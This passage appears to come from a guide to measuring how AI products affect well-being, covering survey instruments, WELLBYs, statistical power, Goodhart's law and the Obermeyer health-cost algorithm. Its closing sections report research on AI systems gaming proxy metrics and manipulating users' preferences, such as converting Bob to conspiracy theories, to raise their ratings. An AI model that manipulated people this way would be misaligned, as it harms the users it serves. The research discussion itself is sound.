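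There appears to be no published assessment that applies all five activities to a deployed AI system, though companies may have carried some out privately. The shortage extends beyond this standard. *Toward Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for Users' Digital Well-Being* reviewed 240 papers and found that few turned human-centred values into structured, repeatable ways of designing and assessing systems.

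The closest documented use is a design method that borrows from IEEE 7010. In *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024) point out that the standard does not directly help designers turn an assessment into changes to a product. Their method adds design and implementation steps, and three master's students at Delft University of Technology tried it.

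One student, who was designing a dating app, learned from the literature that such apps affect autonomy and connection with others. She held workshops with users, then asked people testing her prototype how well it let them express their true selves. Another student designed a feature to help Spotify listeners explore unfamiliar genres. Her indicator of well-being was how much more unfamiliar music they listened to, on the hypothesis that this leads to personal growth. This indicator measures engagement, and the hypothesis linking it to well-being could be wrong.

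Experts rated the students' designs moderately high for feasibility, desirability and the plausibility of the intended benefits. But the students tested only prototypes, so nobody knows whether the designs would have improved anyone's life. One student remarked that "you don't really know when you are doing it right."

### Indicators from one community

*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes My Wellness Check, a much larger local measure that the same Delft group had built earlier. The group developed this survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, after the university's management asked how to support students and staff who were stuck at home. They call it an intelligent system, though the software mainly collected answers and people decided how to respond to them.

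The designers began with general factors from theories of well-being, then interviewed about 15 students and 7 staff to find concrete signs of each. For material well-being, the survey asked about the ergonomics of home workspaces. About 40 students then completed a draft survey over video chat and criticised the questions aloud. After the first rounds, the designers checked which questions predicted life satisfaction. They also held workshops in which 20 to 40 people, including students, psychologists and deans, read several hundred written answers each and proposed what the university should do.

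The home working environment was a strong predictor of well-being, so the university paid for ergonomic chairs and desks. Management could have learned from a low average for life satisfaction that something was wrong, but not that people needed better chairs and desks.

In June 2021, the designers compared their local survey with two established questionnaires, the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale and the College Student Subjective Wellbeing Questionnaire. They asked 2,062 students how satisfied they were with their lives, then randomly assigned each student to one of the three. Answers to the local survey accounted for 75% of the variation in life satisfaction (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.75), compared with 51% for the Warwick-Edinburgh scale and 42% for the college questionnaire. Students also found the local survey more worthwhile, although it took about two minutes longer and tired them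 more.

The comparison gave the local survey two advantages. It had 79 items, far more than either of the other instruments, and its designers had used earlier rounds to learn which items predicted life satisfaction. When only its tick-box items were used, its *R*<sup>2</sup> was 0.53, about the same as that of the Warwick-Edinburgh scale. The experiment therefore shows that consulting the community did not produce a worse instrument, which had been a worry, but it is weak evidence that local questions are individually better.

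It also can't show that the whole exercise helped. Students' average life satisfaction fell from 6.4 in June 2020 to 5.3 in March 2021, then rose to 6.1 in November 2021. But students had returned to campus by then, there was no comparison university, and the designers did not statistically evaluate any of the university's actions.

Consultation has its own biases. In the last round, 1,492 of the university's 27,270 students completed the survey, about 5%, and these respondents may not have been typical. The designers also encouraged university leaders to comment on which questions to ask. This made the leaders more willing to act on the answers but gave them influence over a survey that partly assessed their performance.

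### Standard or local indicators

The main argument for standard indicators is that they allow comparison. IEEE (2020) promised "unifying, cross-sector metrics" when it announced IEEE 7010, and a buyer choosing between two tutoring programs needs metrics that apply to both. Researchers have also tested established questionnaires on many people, though a developer who rewords a question can't assume those tests still apply. Local surveys tend to change as their designers learn. My Wellness Check had no rating of academic experience until its fourth student round and had dropped its rating of studying at home by the fifth, so neither rating covers the whole period. The life satisfaction question stayed in all five rounds, and the designers also judged their local questions against it.

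Local indicators are better at detecting small effects. Suppose the study-help assistant lowers a pupil's anxiety about mathematics by 1 point out of 10, which in turn lowers their general anxiety by only 0.1. An 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 16σ<sup>2</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> people per group, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If σ is 2 for both questions, the school needs 64 pupils per group to detect the effect on mathematics anxiety and 6,400 for general anxiety. A school that asked only the general question would almost certainly conclude that the assistant made no difference.

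For most developers, the sensible choice is to use both kinds. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, recommends established scales alongside outcomes specific to the decision or behaviour under study. The 2024 design method also pairs the two. To measure social connectedness, for example, a designer would use a tested scale for social well-being and also ask how often people see each other and how those meetings go. The scale measures the benefit itself, and the specific questions cover possible causes that a designer can change.

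The school should therefore keep the standard anxiety question, add the one about homework next to it, and leave the wording of both unchanged until the trial ends. If homework anxiety falls and general anxiety doesn't change, the assistant may still be working, because a few hundred pupils are too few to show the effect on general anxiety. If general anxiety clearly rises compared with the booklet group, the school should go back to the pupils and ask what else has changed, starting with how late they are staying up.

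## Questionnaires and scales: what they measure and where they err

A developer who wants a standard measure, such as the school's general anxiety question, rarely has to write one. The table below lists eight widely used questionnaires.

| Instrument | Typical item, in paraphrase | Scoring | Suitable time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-evaluation ladder (Cantril ladder) | Where do you stand now between the worst and the best possible life for you? | One answer from 0 to 10 | Months to years |
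| Satisfaction with Life Scale | My life is close to the one I would want | Five statements rated 1 to 7; total from 5 to 35 | Months to years |
| Affect ratings | How worried did you feel yesterday? | Each feeling from 0 to 10; positive and negative feelings kept apart | One day, repeated over weeks |
| PERMA Profiler | How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing? | 23 questions from 0 to 10; an average for each of five aspects | Months |
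| VanderWeele's 12-item flourishing measure | I know what my purpose in life is | Two questions from 0 to 10 in each of six domains; averages by domain or overall | Months to years |
| Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale | I feel free to choose what I do | 24 statements rated 1 to 5; separate averages for each need | Weeks to months |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, three-item version | How often do you feel left out? | Each answer from 1 to 3; total from 3 to 9 | Weeks to months |
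| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | How often has feeling down bothered you in the past two weeks? | Nine symptoms from 0 to 3; total from 0 to 27 | Two weeks, repeated |

PERMA stands for positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement, the five parts of well-being in psychologist Martin Seligman's model. The need-satisfaction scale comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others) to do well. Affect ratings and the PHQ-9 cover a fixed period. For the others, the last column is a rough guide to how long a real change might take to show.

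The PHQ-9 screens for depression, so it is a poor measure of benefit for people who are well. A user who scores 1 out of 27 can improve by only one point. One item concerns thoughts of self-harm, so a developer who includes it needs somebody ready to act on the answers.

The second edition of the OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) is a good starting point for wording questions. It was written for national surveys, but most of the advice also applies here. It gives priority to three topics: satisfaction with life, the sense that what one does is worthwhile and, new in this edition, pain. It recommends a scale from 0 to 10 with labels only at the two ends, such as "not at all satisfied" and "completely satisfied". People interpret labels like "somewhat satisfied" differently, and they are more likely to treat the steps as equal when the steps are numbered. Questions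 about feelings should cover 24 hours or less, because people remember longer periods less accurately.

The OECD also advises against having one person answer for another. By the same reasoning, an assistant's guess at a user's mood from their messages should not replace asking the user. Close to 90% of OECD countries measure life satisfaction in national surveys, so a developer who copies the survey wording exactly can compare users with the general population. The guidelines are meant for adults and older teenagers, and the OECD plans separate advice for children.

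### The well-being-adjusted life year

Life satisfaction is also the basis of a unit for comparing very different projects, the well-being-adjusted life year or WELLBY. What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) defines it as a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year, on the usual scale of 0 to 10. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

WELLBYs = people × average change in points × years

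Suppose 10,000 adults use a companion chatbot for six months and are on average 0.2 points more satisfied than a comparison group. The benefit is 10,000 people × 0.2 points × 0.5 years = 1,000 WELLBYs. A background paper for HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. At that value, the benefit would be worth £13 million.

The unit counts every person and every point equally, so raising someone from 2 to 3 is worth the same as raising someone else from 8 to 9. Many people would disagree. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) found that participants' choices between gambles over described lives implied an aversion to inequality. A developer can report how the gains are distributed as well as their total. The total still depends on the 0.2, which several kinds of error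 can distort.

### Mood, question order and survey method

How people rate their lives as a whole may depend partly on conditions at the moment they answer. In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people they phoned on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than people they phoned on rainy days. Later studies with far larger samples mostly found that the weather had little or no effect.

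Moods that vary at random make an average noisier without pushing it up or down, but moods that differ systematically between groups bias the comparison. If companion users see the question at the end of a pleasant conversation and the comparison group gets it by email on a Monday morning, some of the difference in their scores comes from the timing. The OECD recommends spreading interviews over all days of the week. This matters most for questions about yesterday's feelings.

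The survey method also affects people's answers. According to the OECD, people report higher well-being over the phone than in person, and most comparisons find that they report lower well-being on the web, though the gap may be small. In the benefit statement for the companion chatbot, the comparison group gets a weekly call from a volunteer. If the volunteer also reads out the survey while chatbot users answer in the app, the chatbot could look worse than it is.

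Earlier questions can also influence later ones. The OECD advises putting well-being questions near the start, going from general to specific, and never placing them straight after questions about income, employment or discrimination. The school should therefore ask about general anxiety before homework anxiety. It should leave any question about how helpful the assistant was until the end, so that pupils don't judge their lives with the assistant in mind.

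### People who use the scale differently

Two people with the same level of well-being may rate it differently, one as a 7 and the other as an 8. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measured such differences with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody. For example, people rated the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. If two people see the same circle and one consistently gives higher ratings, they use the scale differently.

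Among 3,358 online workers, two numbers per person described the pattern well:

reported score = *a* + *b* × score on the average person's scale

The shifter *a* moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretcher *b* sets how much of the scale they use. If two users each improve by 10 points on the average person's well-being scale, the one with *b* = 0.5 reports a gain of 5 and the one with *b* = 1.5 reports 15. Subtracting each person's earlier score removes *a* if it has stayed the same, but doesn't remove *b*. Only about half of the variation in shifters persisted when the researchers tested people again, typically seven weeks later.

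Differences in scale use matter more for some questions than for others. Adjusting for them barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Together with a correction for random response error, the adjustment also cut estimated inequality in well-being, measured as the variance between people, by more than half. Developers should therefore be especially careful when reporting that an assistant has narrowed the gap between its happiest and unhappiest users.

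Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that a sizeable share of respondents use only a few round numbers, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. A user who only picks 0, 5 or 10 can't report a one-point improvement.

Random assignment deals with most of this, because both groups then contain similar mixtures of high scorers, low scorers and rounders.

### Adaptation and shifting standards

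People get used to many changes in their circumstances, so a benefit may fade. Suppose a new assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.4 points in the first week, and the gain then falls steadily to nothing over six months. The average gain is 0.2 points, so each user receives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 WELLBYs. A developer who surveyed users only in the first week and assumed the gain lasted all six months would report 0.2 WELLBYs, twice the actual benefit. The questionnaire is accurate here, and the error comes from using it only once. It is a separate moral question whether someone who has grown content with bad conditions is doing well.

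The same answers could also arise if the user still feels better after six months but has become stricter about what deserves an 8. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call this rescaling. Let *s* be how satisfied someone really is and *f* the rule by which they turn it into a number. Under adaptation, *s* falls back while *f* stays the same, whereas under rescaling *s* stays up while *f* changes. Both can produce the same reported scores, and Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated the two.

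Their own method uses people's memories of their past well-being. Suppose a user answers 6 in January and 6 in July, but says in July that January was a 4. If they remember January correctly and are now judging it by July's standards, their life has improved by 2 points. Prati and Senik applied this idea to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, allowing for memory errors, and found a substantial rise in well-being where the reported scores were flat. In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figures show the large fall one would expect after the Russian invasion.

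The Ukrainian result makes rescaling plausible, and most respondents also told the researchers that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed somewhat over time. But people may instead misremember how satisfied they were. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), the same two economists compared the past satisfaction that more than 50,000 Europeans recalled with what they had reported at the time. On average, people understated their past happiness and overstated their improvement. Either faulty memory or stricter standards would produce this pattern, so the corrected figures depend on how much of the gap one attributes to each.

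A randomised trial cancels out shifts in standards that affect both groups equally, but not those the product causes. For example, a tutoring program might show pupils how much mathematics they don't yet know, and they could then rate their competence lower than the comparison group does, despite solving more problems. Asking pupils at the end to rate their earlier competence again would help detect this, as would a mathematics test.

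### Whether averages can rank two groups

All these calculations treat answers as quantities, so going from 3 to 4 counts as the same change as going from 7 to 8. If the answers give only an order, averages become much harder to interpret. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that ordered answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average, unless researchers add assumptions about how happiness is distributed. This holds even if everyone answers honestly and uses the scale in the same way.

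In a 2016 draft, Bond and Lang give an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier, with fewer people giving the lowest answer and more giving the highest. To estimate averages, suppose that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and put the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1. The percentages then imply a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59 for group A, and a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68 for group B. Under these assumptions, B has a higher mean but also a wider spread, and its unhappiest members are unhappier than A's.

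If only the order matters, we can replace every level of happiness *x* with −e<sup>−*cx*</sup>, where *c* is any positive number. This preserves the order but gives more weight to differences among unhappy people. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ gets a new mean of −e<sup>−*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2</sup>. With *c* = 2, this is about −0.75 for group A and −0.77 for group B, so A is now happier on average. At that value of *c*, a small step near the lower boundary counts about seven times as much as an equal step near the upper one. This may seem too extreme, but we can't show from the survey answers that it is wrong. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they consider plausible.

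One reason to trust satisfaction scores is that they predict what people do next. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital in the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the event better than a set of economic and social variables that included income and education. Some margins were tiny, but for job changes in Britain the score explained 4.4% of the variation, compared with 2.0% for the other variables. The relationship between scores and actions was also roughly linear.

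This is good evidence that the answers contain information, which Bond and Lang don't deny. They point out that school test scores predict wages even though the scores are only ordinal. The nearly straight line is more relevant to whether the steps on the scale are equal. But it shows that they are only if the chance of leaving a job rises in proportion to how bad the job feels, and nobody has an independent way to check that.

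Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, took a more direct approach by asking people in Britain and the United States to place the answers 0 to 10 along a line, spaced as they had meant them. They scored each person's spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average was 0.17, which they call mildly non-linear. Someone who made five of the ten steps about three times as wide as the other five would get that score, so the departures from equal spacing are not trivial for an individual. But they follow no common pattern, so they should partly cancel out in a group average.

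Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. Some relabelling of the answers could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates, but only about 25% if the relabelling was no more uneven than people's actual use of the scale. Among the papers' main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level, such reversals almost disappeared. Ratios between effects, such as how much extra income would make up for unemployment, were much more sensitive to relabelling. "The assistant is better than the booklet" is therefore a safer conclusion than "the assistant is worth twice as much as the booklet", and any conversion into WELLBYs or pounds depends on ratios of this second kind.

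A developer can check whether relabelling the answers could reverse a result by comparing, for each answer from 0 to 9, the share of each group that gave that answer or a lower one. If the assistant group's share is smaller every time, no relabelling can reverse the result. Bond and Lang's group B passes this check, with 19% against 20% and 72% against 80%. Their reversal relies on differences among people who gave the same answer. Such differences can be large when there are only three broad categories. Eleven categories leave less room for them, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that a continuous scale gave almost the same results as the 0 to 10 scale. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) proposes using response times to learn more about these hidden differences, since people tend to answer faster when they are far from the boundary between two answers. Bond and Lang's argument is a good reason not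 to rely on a small difference between three-category averages, but a weak reason to doubt the direction of a clear result on a scale of 0 to 10.

### Why broad scales often miss a product's effect

A scale can be accurate and still show nothing, as with the school's general anxiety question. The rough formula for the size of a trial, 16σ<sup>2</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> people per group, follows from a short calculation. Let the effect size *d* be δ/σ, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference, in the same units, is √(2/*n*). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar (80% power), the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. So *d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*), which gives

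*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup>/*d*<sup>2</sup>

The trial needs 392 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, 1,568 for 0.1 and 6,272 for 0.05, so halving the effect quadruples the number needed. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10, those effects are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 points.

Broad scales shrink a product's measured effect by averaging in items the product doesn't change. VanderWeele and Teubner suggest using the 12-item flourishing measure in randomised trials of AI products. Suppose a companion chatbot raises the answers to both relationship questions by 0.6 points and doesn't change the other ten. The overall average rises by 0.6 × 2/12 = 0.1 points. If the standard deviation is 2 for the relationship score and 1.5 for the overall average, the effects are 0.3 and 0.067 standard deviations respectively. A developer would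 need about 175 people per group to detect the change in the relationship score, but about 3,530 per group to detect the change in the overall average.

People who ignore the product dilute the effect further. If only one person in five uses an assistant, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations among users becomes 0.04 across everyone offered it, and the trial needs 9,800 people per group instead of 392. Analysing only those who used it would bring back self-selection. A better remedy is to survey everyone at the start as well and adjust for their first answers. If the first and last answers correlate at 0.6, this reduces the required number by 0.6<sup>2</sup>, or 36%, so a trial that needed 1,568 people would need about 1,004.

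A large company could recruit 10,000 people for a trial, but a school could not, and small trials are often reported as showing no effect. With 392 people per group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.28 points of life satisfaction. A finding of no difference would still be compatible with a gain or loss of up to 0.28 points per person, worth about £3,600 a year at the Treasury's central value. The developer should publish the margin of error alongside the result.

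Narrow scales need fewer participants, but they miss effects outside what they measure. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, worry that self-reported loneliness can miss a loss of social skills. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may not feel lonely, yet may gradually get worse at connecting with people. They recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural indicators, which for a companion chatbot might include how often users see friends.

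The choice of scale also depends on how severe the problem is. *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing* (2026) evaluated a programme in England that connected people with nature-based community activities. The WELLBY worked less well for the more expensive services for people with severe mental health needs, and the study suggests that clinical measures may suit those services better. The developer of a chatbot for people with depression would therefore do better to base the trial's size on the PHQ-9 than on life satisfaction.

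For the companion chatbot, the loneliness scale is the natural main measure because the stated benefit is less loneliness. The developer could easily add a single life satisfaction question. A trial of 400 people per group would probably be too small to show a benefit on that question, but it would have a good chance of detecting a loss of half a point. Better loneliness scores should not be allowed to hide such a loss.

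## Why optimising a partial measure can harm what it leaves out

A trial that tracks only loneliness can miss a fall in life satisfaction, and training a chatbot to improve users' loneliness scores can cause that fall. Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount the law's origin. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had kept a stable relationship with it, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

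*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in which Goodhart's law covers at least four different failures. In regressional Goodhart, the measure matches the goal only loosely, so choosing the top scorers also selects for errors that raise the score. A basketball team that picked players on height alone would miss shorter players who are better. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal moved together. Pupils who practise for 40 minutes an evening may learn more than those who practise for 20, but four hours might not be better still.

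Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model that predicts quality may learn to rely on length. Selecting the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains.

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the measure. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals made patients queue in ambulances or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so when surveyed. Some hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department, which did shorten the queue, but at the expense of patients the target didn't cover. Optimising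 a measure can harm what it leaves out in this way without any cheating, whenever people shift a fixed amount of effort towards what is counted.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose the developer of a tutoring program has ten units of effort to divide between a measured good, *x*, such as skill at exam questions, and an unmeasured one, *y*, such as curiosity about mathematics. Well-being is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The metric is √*x*.

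| *x* | *y* | Metric | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The metric rises throughout, but well-being peaks at *x* = 5 and by *x* = 9 has fallen back to its level at *x* = 1. A small increase in *x* adds 1/(2√*x*) per unit to well-being and, by reducing *y*, subtracts 1/(2√*y*). At *x* = 1 the gain is 0.50 and the loss is 0.17, and at *x* = 5 the two are equal. The last unit, from 9 to 10, adds 0.16 to the metric and lowers well-being by 0.84.

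Early gains do not show that a metric is safe to optimise further. A developer who ran a careful trial while moving from *x* = 1 to *x* = 3 would correctly find that the metric and well-being had both improved. Measuring *y* as well would not be enough to show whether it is safe to continue, because *y* falls from the first step, even while well-being is rising. The developer also has to know how much the lost curiosity matters compared with the extra skill.

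### When any incomplete objective ends badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and the designer gives an AI system an objective that covers only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. They make four main assumptions:

- People's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
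- Resources are scarce. A state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute *k* has a lowest possible level, *b<sub>k</sub>*.
- The system keeps improving its objective until it approaches the highest value that is feasible.

The theorem assumes that, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, optimising any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it covers ends with utility no higher than *u*, however low *u* is, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if every incomplete objective has this effect, the set must be compact. The assumption holds, for example, when utility and resource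 use are both sums with one term per attribute, the benefit of each attribute per unit of resources shrinks towards zero, and the resources needed to increase an attribute further never become negligible.

So including 19 out of 20 attributes is not enough to prevent the harm, and neither is changing the optimisation algorithm. But the proviso about how far an attribute can fall matters, because in the ten-unit example *y* can't go below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16. The theorem also describes where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins.

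Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of their four values can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the system starts from a feed with high diversity and community well-being, the total first rises, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the designer chooses for it to maximise.

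They derive two remedies. One is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. They admit this is hard when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and unknown. It may also leave the system little room to improve the objective. In the ten-unit example, all the effort is already in use, so *x* can't rise while *y* stays fixed.

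The other remedy is to update the objective at short intervals. Each time, people look at the state of the world and choose the *J* attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps then bring real improvement, as long as the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one. Without that assumption, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state in their model. For the tutoring program, updating would mean rewarding exam skill until *x* = 5 and then stopping. Somebody has to notice that point, which requires measuring curiosity at least occasionally. Surveys that are too slow for daily training could be used for this.

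Another approach is to optimise less hard. Thomas and Uminsky mention "quantilizers", which choose at random among alternatives, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. This gives up some of the benefit, and it works only if the developer knows a safe range of actions to choose from.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop creative thinking and curiosity in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, because paying people for one task also draws their attention away from others.

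Let *B*<sub>1</sub> be the value of a little more basic skill and *B*<sub>2</sub> the value of a little more higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Let *k* be the amount of higher-order teaching lost for each unit of basic teaching gained. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

α = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *k* × *B*<sub>2</sub>

If the two skills are equally valuable and *k* is 0.8, the bonus should be a fifth of what the basic skill is worth. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, *k* is negative and the bonus should be larger than *B*<sub>1</sub>.

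In the extreme case, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worthless. The builder can switch effort freely between the two, so any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all their effort into that and none into detail. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even though the homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time.

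*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract that doesn't cover everything. The comparison is limited because a fixed wage, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, relies on people doing some work without a bonus and dividing it among tasks as the employer asks. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is probably to train it only lightly on the metric, so that most of its behaviour still comes from the rest of its training.

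Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise employers to put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. This is easier to apply to AI systems than their other recommendation. For example, a school could use a program trained on test scores for drills and leave open-ended discussion to a teacher.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented real case comes from American hospitals, which run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that, according to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, had been in use since at least 2013. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs,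 but it predicted how much each patient would cost the following year.

The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

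The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias came from using cost as the target, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. These barriers reduced spending on Black patients, so an algorithm that predicted spending accurately reproduced their effects.

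To test the effect of the target, they trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs found in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

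The three models have similar accuracy on the usual measures, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last. Someone who judged the models on cost alone would have chosen the first.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

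The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to include the new target in a later version.

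Adding more inputs would not have solved the problem. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the same records. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so adding it can make a prediction of need worse. If cost had differed from need only by random, independent noise, extra inputs would generally have helped.

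### Changing the people who give the score

In all these cases, the system raises its score by shifting effort or places. It can also do so by changing the people whose answers or choices make up the metric. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, soothing her worries about health might score better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a diet she had asked the assistant to help her avoid.

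In their model, a person's state of mind at time *t*, θ<sub>*t*</sub>, covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how they rate each action. A system that maximises ratings as people give them is maximising the sum of these ratings, *R*<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub>, over time. But its actions also affect θ, so it can raise the sum by moving people into states where they give higher ratings.

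In a numerical example, Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead scores highest by converting him. Rating every step by Bob's original preferences prevents this. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system scores highest by keeping him one, even if he later changes his mind.

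Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. A short horizon rules out slow persuasion but favours clickbait, because the loss of trust it causes appears only later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or be too cautious to be practical. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if Bob would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind he might reach, and in his case only inaction qualifies. They also note that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. A tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to enjoy algebra changes the pupil's ratings in much the same way, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate.

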